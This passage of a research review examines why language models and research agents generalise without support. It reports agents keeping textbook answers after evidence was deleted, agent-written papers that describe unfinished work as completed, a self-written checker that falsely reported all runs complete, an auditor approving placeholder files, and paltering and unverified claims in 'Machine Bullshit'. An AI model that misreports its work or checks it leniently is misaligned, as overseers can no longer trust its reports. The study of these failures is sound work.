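In one question, the agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent reported that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The answer makes biological sense, but the agent did not get it from the dataset.

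After such deletions, the Claude Code agents still earned 77% of the available credit for the original answers. In 35% of runs, they said that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting", and it occurred in about 29% of all runs with deleted evidence. The other 65% of runs, in which the agent gave no such warning, are arguably more worrying.

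The format accounts for part of this, because the agents had to choose an option and could sometimes use the remaining data to rule out the others. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, credit for the original answers fell by more than half, and accuracy on intact data did not fall. Allowing models to answer "random" had a similar effect in the number-series experiment.

Ignoring reversed evidence is harder to excuse, because the data clearly support another option. The agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. A biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology but would be expected to mention the conflict, and in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agents did not. They gave some warning in a separate field, where they reported whether the data supported their answer. They claimed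 full support in only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer, compared with 84% of those that followed the reversed data.

Zhang and Li tested whether prior knowledge was responsible by replacing the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes. Agents then followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could evidently analyse the data, so the gene names must have led them to rely on prior knowledge instead. A laboratory that studies an unusual tissue may therefore get the textbook answer back as if it came from its own data.

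More capable models did not score higher in Zhang and Li's test. The score was the share of answers that were correct on the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was removed, and changed to match the evidence when it was reversed. Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, Opus 5.5 35%, GPT-5.6 Sol 33% and Sonnet 5 31%. Haiku's lead is partly due to answers that changed without any warning that evidence was missing. The ranking is uncertain because the test had only 18 questions.

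### Checks that miss the missing work

An agent has little reason to design its own tests when a question has a known answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave agents 15 open research problems, most from scientists at US national laboratories. Each agent received an existing paper with its code and data, a direction for further research, and the conditions a follow-up paper had to meet. The nine models were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

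None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed at least one integrity check. Many of these failures were fabricated details, such as the 68 papers that described work as completed when the agent had not done it. Misleading comparisons or conclusions, the category closest to unsupported generalisation, appeared in 21 papers. None of those 21 came from Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the strongest models have improved here. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, so its results may be somewhat inflated.

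Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the agents' traces. In 58, they found *lenient self-verification*, in which an agent treats a limited check as proof of a broader claim or accepts a result despite contrary evidence. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check whether the experiments were complete, but copied the list of experiments from the launch program rather than from the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent relied on this result in later reviews.

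The rate of 58 in 64 is high, but a single lenient check in a run of many hours seems to have been enough to count. The sample also may not represent the newest models well. Lee and colleagues say that it spans all nine agents, but they report a total of 105 papers in this part of the study and 135 elsewhere. Seven agents with 15 papers each would make 105, so some of the analysis may date from before they added Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

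They also found "insufficient backtracking" in 34 traces, which is a different fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its method did worse than the baseline on all three materials used to test whether it transferred. It stopped trying to improve the method and wrote a paper that reported the shortfall, giving up on the scientists' target without claiming to have reached it.

*AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) cites a similar pattern in another benchmark, DeployBench. In 97 of 154 failures, the agent stopped after confirming that it had met a weaker target than the task required.

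### Confirmation announced from noise

Agon is a research system that Sun and colleagues built and used in more than ten fields. Its agents have separate roles, such as scientist, coder and auditor, and run on unspecified versions of Claude Code, Codex, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM.

Sun and colleagues report that the system wrote "the hypothesis is confirmed" about results that were statistically indistinguishable from noise. It also treated a trial run of five episodes as a finished result. In another case, the system cited a fall in training error from 0.37 to 0.09 as evidence that a robot-control model was learning. The model had become better at imitating its training examples but had not completed any task in simulation.

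Agon also explained bad results without investigating them. A programming error had reversed the rewards in a search algorithm, so the algorithm explored the worst option at every step. Agon attributed the poor performance to the algorithm's built-in preference for exploration. This is premature abstraction because Agon named a cause without checking the reward values, which would have exposed the error.

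These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. Sun and colleagues give no counts, and they chose the examples to support their argument that research still needs human judgment.

One of the most detailed accounts is in an appendix that Agon itself wrote, which is a reason for caution given the failures it describes. It reports that an auditor agent approved a robotics project's results after checking that the folders existed and contained the right number of files. More than 30 of the files held only placeholders, but the system went on to draft a paper. Sun and colleagues later gave a single model the same files and asked it to decide the next step, without mentioning a problem. The model opened the files and immediately found that the required results were missing.

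## Vague statements that sound like insight

A language model can make claims so vague that no evidence could contradict them, unlike an agent's claim that its experiments are complete, which a reader can check by opening the files. The model might mention a "deeper pattern" without naming it, end a paragraph with a maxim, or call something significant without giving a reason. A fact-checker will find nothing false in such a sentence, and many readers will agree with it.

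### Two questions to ask of a sentence

A reader can ask whether a sentence would fit a different subject equally well, and what observation would count against it. Suppose a model writes this about a town library:

> In March, the library began staying open until nine on Thursdays. Evening loans rose from 40 a week to 65. The change underscores the library's vital role in the community. It also points to a deeper shift in how people relate to shared spaces. Sometimes the smallest changes open the biggest doors.

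| Sentence | Would it fit another subject? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| "In March, the library began staying open until nine on Thursdays." | No, it describes one library's hours. | A timetable with a different closing time |
| "Evening loans rose from 40 a week to 65." | No, the figures belong to this library. | The loan records |
| "The change underscores the library's vital role in the community." | Yes, it would fit a swimming pool or a bus route. | Nothing obvious. If loans had fallen, the model could have written that a vital service needed more support. |
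| "It also points to a deeper shift in how people relate to shared spaces." | Yes, it would fit a park or a café. | Nothing, until the model names the shift |
| "Sometimes the smallest changes open the biggest doors." | Yes, it would fit almost anything. | Nothing, because "sometimes" allows for every small change that achieved little |

A more useful ending would be "The later hours attracted people who work during the day." The library could test this by checking who took out the extra loans. The model may have no evidence for this claim either. Both tests detect only vagueness, so a sentence can pass them and still be an unsupported generalisation.

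### The Barnum effect

People often accept general statements as descriptions of themselves in particular, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, demonstrated it with 39 students in his introductory psychology class. The students filled in a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions, and a week later each received a personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book.

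Thirty-four of the students gave the sketch a 4 or 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, for how well it revealed their character. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. Sixteen students gave the sketch a 5, but only two accepted every statement, so at least 14 gave the top rating to a description they did not entirely accept.

The students may have judged most of the statements correctly. For example, 38 accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", which is true of many people. Their mistake was to credit the questionnaire. All but one rated it 4 or 5, although Forer had not used their answers.

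Forer calls a statement that applies equally well to most people "universally valid", and compares it to the fact that a vertebrate has two eyes. Anyone can check that fact, but it doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. A sentence can be easy to check and still tell the reader nothing specific about its subject. Other sentences fit only one subject but couldn't be refuted by any record, such as "The lit windows are the library's quiet answer to the cinema across the road."

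The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show how much higher the students would have rated a genuine description. It does show that a user's agreement is weak evidence that an assistant has learned something from the user's data. If an assistant that reads phone records tells people they are "balancing competing demands", most will probably recognise themselves. A developer could test for this by giving some users an explanation written for someone else. If users rated both explanations equally highly, their ratings would be no evidence that the assistant had used their records.

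### Four types of machine bullshit

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested language models for empty and misleading language. They took their main term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They divide it into four types:

- *Empty rhetoric* is fluent, persuasive wording without substance, such as a description of a red car that "combines style, charm, and adventure".
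- *Weasel words* are vague qualifiers and unnamed authorities that avoid a firm statement, as when "studies suggest" that a product "may" help in "some cases".
- *Unverified claims* are confident statements without evidence, such as that a drone service significantly reduces delivery times.
- *Paltering* is the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.

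The last three sentences about the library are closest to empty rhetoric. Weasel words can also make a claim impossible to refute, although they are sometimes accurate. Unverified claims are usually more definite. The drone company's claim isn't vague, because customers could time their deliveries, but it lacks evidence. The same is true of the causes that models gave for unusual days in phone data.

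One answer can contain several types. Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to sell a used red car with engine misfires and a history of minor accidents. The model wrote that the colour was "sure to turn heads" and that the misfires "may be an easy fix for someone handy with cars". The remark about the colour adds nothing useful. The remark about the misfires discloses the problem, but the model had no information about how hard the repair would be.

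### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues also propose a Bullshit Index, which measures how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs. To estimate a belief, they ask the model whether a statement is true and record the probability *p* that it assigns to "yes". The claim *y* is 1 if the model asserts the statement to the user and 0 if it denies it. The index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *σ*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

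Here *r* is the correlation between belief and claim, *μ*₁ is the average belief in the statements the model asserted, *μ*₀ the average belief in those it denied, *σ* the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* the share of statements it asserted.

Suppose a shopping assistant gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 that four televisions support HDR, a picture format. If it tells a customer that only the first two do, *μ*₁ is 0.85, *μ*₀ is 0.15, *σ* is about 0.35 and *q* is 0.5, so the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it says that only the televisions at 0.9 and 0.1 support HDR, both averages are 0.5 and the index is 1. If it says that only the last two do, the correlation is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. Systematic lying can therefore produce the same index as honesty, which is why Liang and colleagues also check the sign of the correlation.

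The index can't detect vagueness because it only works on statements that a model can believe to be true or false and then assert or deny. "This television speaks to how we live now" doesn't provide a clear belief or a clear claim. If the assistant added this sentence to all four honest answers, its index would still be 0.01.

A high index is not always evidence of indifference to truth either. Liang and colleagues calculated it for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o in scenarios where the assistant knew of a drawback, such as a fund's high risks. They treated disclosing the drawback as the claim. The models scored 0.952 and 0.987, close to the maximum. But if a model correctly believes that nearly every drawback exists, its beliefs hardly vary, so its disclosures have little to correlate with. A model that disclosed every drawback would have no score, because the formula needs some undisclosed ones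 for comparison. The correlations printed beside these scores, −0.48 and −0.13, would give indices of 0.52 and 0.87, so these correlations are probably ten times too large.

*Output first* (2026), a conference talk, instead proposes defining bullshit by a model's output, without estimating the model's beliefs. Such a definition could cover vague sentences, but someone would still have to decide which sentences are vague.

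### Effects of training and step-by-step reasoning

Liang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge whether each answer contained empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims or paltering. They used three test sets. *Marketplace* has 1,200 shopping scenarios in which the customer can see only the prices and has to ask the assistant about everything else. *BullshitEval* has 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, including financial advisers and estate agents. The third set contains political questions, statements about human rights and conspiracy theories.

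The researchers compared small Llama models before and after *preference training*, which makes a model more likely to give the kind of answers people rate highly. The table shows how much each type increased.

| Type | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
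| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |

Answers also became more definite where they should have been uncertain. When the product information did not specify whether an item had the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8b answered that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285.

These results are probably near the worst case for preference training, because the training rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. The trained models came from the same earlier study as the Marketplace scenarios, which may be why the increases were largest in those scenarios. According to the project page for *Machine Bullshit*, simulating a conversation's consequences before asking people to rate it greatly reduces the problem.

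Empty rhetoric had no significant effect on the quality of customers' purchases before or after training. Paltering did the most harm after training, followed by unverified claims. The result for empty rhetoric makes sense in a shop, where a customer who needs HDR can ignore a remark about a product's charm. It may not apply to a report, where a vague sentence is sometimes the main conclusion.

Asking models to reason step by step before answering did not reliably help. GPT-4o-mini's use of empty rhetoric rose by 20.9% and its paltering by 11.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 16.4% more unverified claims, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 made fewer. Most models used fewer weasel words. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

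### How well the judge matched people

Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people to check the judge on 30 answers. Ten people judged each answer for each type. In the table, alpha measures how much the people agreed with each other, and kappa measures how much the judge agreed with the majority. Both use the same scale.

| Type | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge matched the majority | Judge's kappa |
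|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70.0% | 0.41 |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83.3% | 0.21 |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 70.0% | 0.39 |

People barely agreed on any of the types, and their agreement on weasel words was close to chance. The judge did well on unverified claims but much worse on empty rhetoric, the type closest to vague insight.

Whenever at least eight of the ten people agreed, the judge agreed with them. Liang and colleagues consider this evidence that the judge is reliable in clear cases, but people can agree this often even when a case isn't clear. If each person independently said "yes" 75% of the time without reading anything, at least eight of the ten would say "yes" to about 53% of the answers.

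In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's verdicts and reasoning and agreed with them 89% to 96% of the time. This shows that people find the judge's explanations acceptable, but it is weaker evidence that they would have reached the same verdicts themselves. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the explanations probably influenced the participants.

### Ratings of profound-sounding nonsense

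A model that finds vague sentences impressive would be a poor judge of other models' writing. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with *pseudo-profound* sentences, which seem deep but mean nothing, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." GPT-4 and five smaller models rated these sentences, along with mundane and motivational ones, from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The paper compared their ratings with those of 198 people from an earlier study.

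On average, the models rated pseudo-profound sentences 3.70 for profundity, while people rated them 2.56. Herrera-Berg and colleagues conclude that people recognised the sentences as not profound, since 2.56 is below the middle of the scale. But a 2 on this scale means "somewhat profound", so people also found some profundity in them.

GPT-4 rated nonsense, mundane sentences and motivational sentences all higher than people did, by about the same amount. This suggests that it gave higher ratings in general rather than favoring nonsense in particular. Including a few example ratings in the prompt lowered its ratings of nonsense to the human level without changing the others, so it could distinguish nonsense when given examples. Asking it to reason step by step had no such effect. Most of the smaller models mainly overrated the nonsense, and one, Tk-Instruct, underrated even the motivational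 sentences.

Llama 2 gave higher ratings with preference training than without it. This is consistent with preference training making models too credulous, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

These results come from 2023 models and cover only how models rate such sentences, not how often they write them. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026), two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, were stricter than people when rating whether 200 strange sentences made sense. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the models rated sense, not profundity.

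The same models were good at inventing contexts that made odd sentences meaningful. With these contexts, people's average rating of the sentences rose from about 3.9 to at least 5.3 out of 7. People rated "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" as nonsense on its own, but as almost fully sensible after Llama described lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to run. Asking a model what it meant by a vague phrase such as "a deeper shift" could therefore be an unreliable check, because the model can probably supply a sensible meaning even if the original sentence had none.

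### Wikipedia's signs of unearned significance

Signs of AI writing, a page by Wikipedia's volunteer editors, collects examples from articles and drafts. Many include a claim that an ordinary fact reflects something larger. An article about Bacnotan, a town in the Philippines, said that its name had changed from Bakunutan under Spanish rule, then described this etymology as evidence of "the enduring legacy of the community's resistance". The article gave no reason for this, and a spelling that the colonisers introduced is weak evidence of resistance to them.

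A vague claim of significance can also come with a fabricated reference. An article about a pancake restaurant in Adelaide described news coverage of nearby incidents as "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue", and the reference given for that sentence did not exist.

The guide suggests that models favour wording that is statistically likely for many subjects, so they replace specific facts with generic praise. For example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry". This would explain why so many of the examples would fit other subjects equally well, but the guide does not test the explanation.

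Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing describes patterns that editors have noticed, but editors have not validated it as a measure of vagueness. It does not include counts of how often the same phrases appear in human and model writing. The editors warn against merely removing the signs, because that can hide more serious problems. For example, deleting "underscoring" from the sentence about the restaurant would not supply the missing reference.

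Human writers use many of the same phrases, and models learned them from human writing. Hicks (2025), in *LLM writing is shallow and superficial*, recommends the guide's section on tone to undergraduates who want to deepen their own analysis. Some signs reflect where a writer comes from. *AI catchphrases*, an older version of the guide from Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, notes that "delve", a word often associated with chatbots, is common in Nigerian business English.

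Even skilled readers who looked for such signs would mistake some human writing for AI writing. In one study that the guide cites, expert readers identified 90% of AI-generated texts and mistook 3.3% of human texts for AI. If 10% of the drafts they checked were AI-generated, about a quarter of the drafts they flagged would be human-written. In another study, readers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts. At the same 10% share, about 85% of the texts these readers flagged would be human-written.

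### When vague wording is honest

Vague wording is sometimes the most accurate available. Liang and colleagues told their judge to look for weasel words, "particularly" qualifiers such as "some", "many", "might" and "could", but honest writers use these words too. In one Marketplace scenario, a customer asked which of three televisions had HDR, but the product information did not specify this for any of them. Before preference training, Llama-3-8b recommended one, warned that it was not certain to have HDR, and suggested checking the specifications. After training, it described two of the televisions as likely to have HDR, with no good reason.

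Both replies contain the word "might", so a judge that relied on qualifiers would flag both. The earlier one is still more honest, because the customer learns from it what is unknown and where to find out. High rates of weasel words in political answers are hard to interpret for the same reason. The rate reached 91% for GPT-4o-mini on one set of questions about conspiracy theories, but "Some people believe that the Moon landings were faked" is true, and deleting "some" would make it less accurate.

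A vague statement can also be a useful start to an investigation. A doctor might tell a patient "something isn't right here" before ordering blood tests that may identify the disease. The same sentence would be much less useful as the conclusion of a medical report.

Some sentences don't need to pass either test because they are not claims about what happened. A definition is one example, since no observation counts against it. Another is a maxim about small changes and big doors at the end of a librarian's retirement speech, which no one would mistake for a finding about Thursday loans.

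## Why models generalise too early

Most explanations for unsupported generalisation come from research on other faults, such as fabricated facts and overconfidence. Each explanation fits some of the cases in this report better than others, and a model could make a single unsupported claim for several of these reasons at once.

### Grading that rewards any answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know", so developers who select models by their scores will tend to select models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

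They propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold. A model with probability *p* of being correct can expect the following score if it answers:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if the probability of being correct, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 0.9. A model that is 60% sure should answer when the penalty is 1, because it would gain 0.2 points on average, but not when the penalty is 3, because it would lose 0.6.

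*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the argument. It includes an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

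### From facts to patterns

The argument applies well to questions that presuppose a pattern. Suppose a model assigns a 5% chance that a number series is random and a 10% chance that its best rule is the expected one. Ordinary grading favours stating the rule. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, both answers would lose points on average, and "I don't know" would be best. This fits the earlier results in which models made fewer unsupported claims when they were allowed to answer "random" or "insufficient data".

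"There is no pattern" is an answer that can be correct, unlike an abstention, and ordinary grading would reward it if tests included enough random series. A model trained only on solvable puzzles can learn to assume that a solution always exists, whatever the penalty for errors. Correcting this would require changing the questions as well as the scoring.

Grading is a weaker explanation for claims that are too broad. Reporting what happened in one trial is safer than stating what happens to patients in general, so a grader who checked only for truth would give a model no reason to widen the finding. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often too specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". Summaries that omit the doses and the 26 weeks are instead too general.

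The 2026 paper also traces some errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It argues mathematically that models learn recurring patterns, such as grammar, but make unavoidable errors about facts that seldom recur. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Pretraining similarly can't teach a model the cause of one student's bad night, because no training text contains it. But a model that explains the night also has the student's records, and could detect that they do not establish a cause.

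### Preference for confident answers

In preference training, developers often use a *reward model*, which learns from human comparisons to score answers in place of human raters. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, the chat model learns to sound confident.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. Ideally, a reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five instead scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at choosing correct answers over wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

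It is less clear whether reward models favour emphasis or only penalise doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work in which plain statements scored higher than emphatic ones, and hedged statements received negative scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites another experiment in which the same answer scored higher when it came with a higher numerical confidence.

Penalising doubt could encourage models to write generics such as "statins reduce heart attacks", which express no doubt. But these experiments varied expressions of confidence, not scope. A reward model could penalise "I'm not sure" without penalising a scope qualifier such as "over 12 weeks", which doesn't express doubt.

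The evidence about vagueness is more direct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judgments and found that the models favoured vague and jargon-filled answers much more than people did. Its measure of disagreement between models and people exceeded 50% for both vagueness and jargon, compared with about 15% for structured answers. Reward models may therefore encourage vague writing that human judges would not have chosen. This could help explain why empty rhetoric increased after preference training in the experiments on machine bullshit.

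The evidence that human raters themselves reward confidence is mostly indirect. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* treats the negative scores for hedges as a sign of bias in the human comparisons. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on emphatic answers in every language tested. But those participants were deciding whether to rely on an answer, whereas raters compare answers and may have time to check them.

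The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the ones used to train leading chatbots. A preference for confidence also cannot explain why a research agent retrieves a list of candidate molecules and never reads it. Some newer training may make models express less confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that training for extended reasoning produces more expressions of uncertainty and more backtracking.

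### Familiar ideas in place of missing evidence

When a model lacks evidence, it is often reasonable for it to rely on what is usually true. In Bayesian terms, missing evidence leaves the prior probabilities unchanged, so the agent that chose PECAM1 after researchers had deleted it from the dataset may have made the best available guess. Its mistake would be to present the guess as a finding from that dataset.

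The best evidence for this cause is the experiment that replaced gene names with codes, after which agents followed reversed data much more often. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide weaker but broader evidence in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They gave 12 models from four companies 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. A program scored how similar the hypotheses were in meaning. For the materials papers, similarity averaged 0.72 between answers by the same model and 0.64 between answers by models from different companies. For the biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69.

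Consulting more models added little variety. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to about 3.6. Bisht and colleagues attribute this convergence partly to preference training, which pulls answers towards what raters already believe. The models may also have learned the same ideas from similar training text, or the papers may have suggested obvious next steps. Comparing these hypotheses with ones from human scientists, and from models before preference training, would help separate these explanations.

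Familiar ideas, such as stress after a bad night or Breakout in an unfamiliar game, can explain which claim a model makes, but not why it states that claim as a conclusion rather than a possibility.

### Checks that models can make but do not use

A model may never check a bad rule that it could reject, or it may check the rule and not act on the result. The earlier cases include both failures. When o3 graded its own number rules separately, it rejected many of them. Agents wrote that the data were insufficient but still gave the original answer.

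Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The table shows the results, with error rates calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
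| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

All four models could therefore have avoided many errors by comparing two of their own answers. The check also removed some correct answers, so ordinary grading discourages developers from using it. But it would be worth using for every model if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about half the credit for a correct one.

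Consistency would be a less reliable test of general claims. A model asked twice to explain random numbers will probably invent two different rules, which the check would catch. If it attributes a bad night to stress both times, the answers will agree and pass the check. Asking another company's model may not help much either, if the models produce the same familiar ideas.

A missing check explains why an unsupported claim stays in the output, but not why the model proposed it. Saying that the model failed to check also describes the behaviour as much as it explains it, because something in training must have made checking rare.

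### Training on a single objective

Bisht and colleagues argue that training on a single fixed objective is one cause of premature generalisation. Scientists pursue several goals at once and change their priorities as results come in, but training usually reduces success to one number chosen in advance. An unexpected result may lower that number and serve no other goal, in which case training would reward the system for discarding it.

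Their example is the search for solid battery electrolytes, materials that carry ions between a battery's electrodes. Suppose the reward measures how well simulations agree with experiments, and one material conducts much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation. A scientist might suspect that the simulation omits resistance at the boundaries between crystal grains, but the system might drop the material and keep the simulation. Discarding this anomaly could lead to an unsupported generalisation, because the remaining results would make the simulation seem accurate for more materials than it is.

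Bisht and colleagues did not test this argument, and the single objective may not be the problem. A system rewarded for accurate predictions about many later materials would benefit from correcting the simulation. ARC-AGI-3 also reduces performance to one number, but an agent that ignores a surprising result will often waste moves later and score worse. The reward therefore has to be lower when ignoring an anomaly leads to worse results later. That is harder to arrange in a laboratory, where an experiment can take months and, as Bisht and colleagues point out, the right objective may change along the way.

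They cite the earlier finding on unused evidence, which shows that agents neglect evidence, but not that a single training objective is the reason.

### Habits learned from human writing

Scientists also overgeneralise, and models learn from their papers. Bisht and colleagues add that journals favour positive results and papers seldom describe abandoned hypotheses. The literature that models are trained on therefore contains many hypotheses that succeeded and few that failed. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which models in simulated discovery tasks could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

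Differences between languages suggest that models imitate how people express certainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* found that 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese were hedges, while 80% of those in Mandarin were emphatic. Both results broadly match documented norms for the languages. A general preference for confidence would not by itself explain the difference.

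Imitation also leaves much unexplained. Three models generalised more broadly than the human experts who summarised the same medical articles. Models that presumably learned from much of the same literature differed greatly in how often they did so. Later training or the choice of training data must explain some of that difference.

### Small transformers and abstract patterns

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, found that very small models learn broad patterns before narrow ones. They used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and an artificial language with four main word categories, M, N, P and Q, always in that order. Narrower rules determined which P words could follow which N words, and which Q words could follow which P words.

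One model learned the main categories by training step 24,000, the intermediate ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. In between, models predicted combinations that never occurred in training. After one type of P word, for example, only 10 of the 40 Q words were possible, but at step 15,000 a model ranked all 40 above every other word, with the possible and impossible ones mixed together. The order from broad to narrow also appeared in the average of 100 models and in six versions of the language with the categories rearranged.

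This resembles premature abstraction, but it is weak evidence about finished chat models. The small models stopped overgeneralising with more training, so the result gives no reason to expect the same errors once training is finished. Each model also had only one layer and represented a word with four numbers. Every sentence followed the broadest pattern and only a quarter followed each of the narrowest ones, so frequency may explain the order in which the models learned the patterns just as well as abstraction does.

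Learning a grammar over many training steps is also different from drawing a conclusion from three complaints in a prompt. A large model might retain overly broad patterns for subjects that are rare in its training text, but the experiment did not test this. Wang and colleagues warn that extrapolating to large models is not easy.

### Remedies and their costs

Developers could correct the reward model before using it in training. Fein and colleagues measured the average difference between a reward model's internal activity for hedged and direct answers, then removed that component from the model's calculations. This reduced the bias against hedging in all five reward models without significantly lowering their accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test. The corrected models still favoured direct answers to questions where they had already ranked the correct answer first, and favoured hedged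 answers to the other questions. The result is promising, but a better reward model does not guarantee that a chat model trained with it will make fewer unsupported claims.

Correcting one bias can also create another. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained not to favour long answers, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a longer correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues more generally that fixing a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere. A reward for hedging could similarly fill reports with caveats.

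Kalai and colleagues tested credit for abstaining by describing it in the prompt, without retraining the models. With a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. Describing the scoring rule therefore helped, but the models remained overconfident. Training on such scores might reduce the overconfidence, but they did not test this.

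Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough to prevent false answers about rare facts. The mathematical argument in the 2026 paper predicts such answers even when the training text contains no errors and many abstentions. One reason may be that another person's admission of ignorance does not show a model where its own knowledge ends.

Models could also be trained on failures. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed chemical syntheses chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists. They propose a public register in which AI systems record hypotheses before testing them, so that later models can learn from the ones that fail. The 2016 model predicted reactions and did not write conclusions, so the study only suggests that records of failure contain useful information.

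Any of these remedies could make models refuse to generalise when the evidence is good. In the number-series experiment, allowing o4-mini to answer "random" made it give far fewer valid rules for nearly ordered series. Training on random series could make this worse if only false rules were penalised. Suppose a model is 70% sure of a rule and thinks there is a 20% chance that the series is random. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a false rule loses 3 and a false "random" loses nothing, then stating the rule loses 0.2 points on average and answering "random" gains 0.2, so the model would deny a pattern it considers likely. If both errors lose 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0, "I don't know" becomes the best answer, and stating the rule becomes worthwhile once the model is more than 75% sure.
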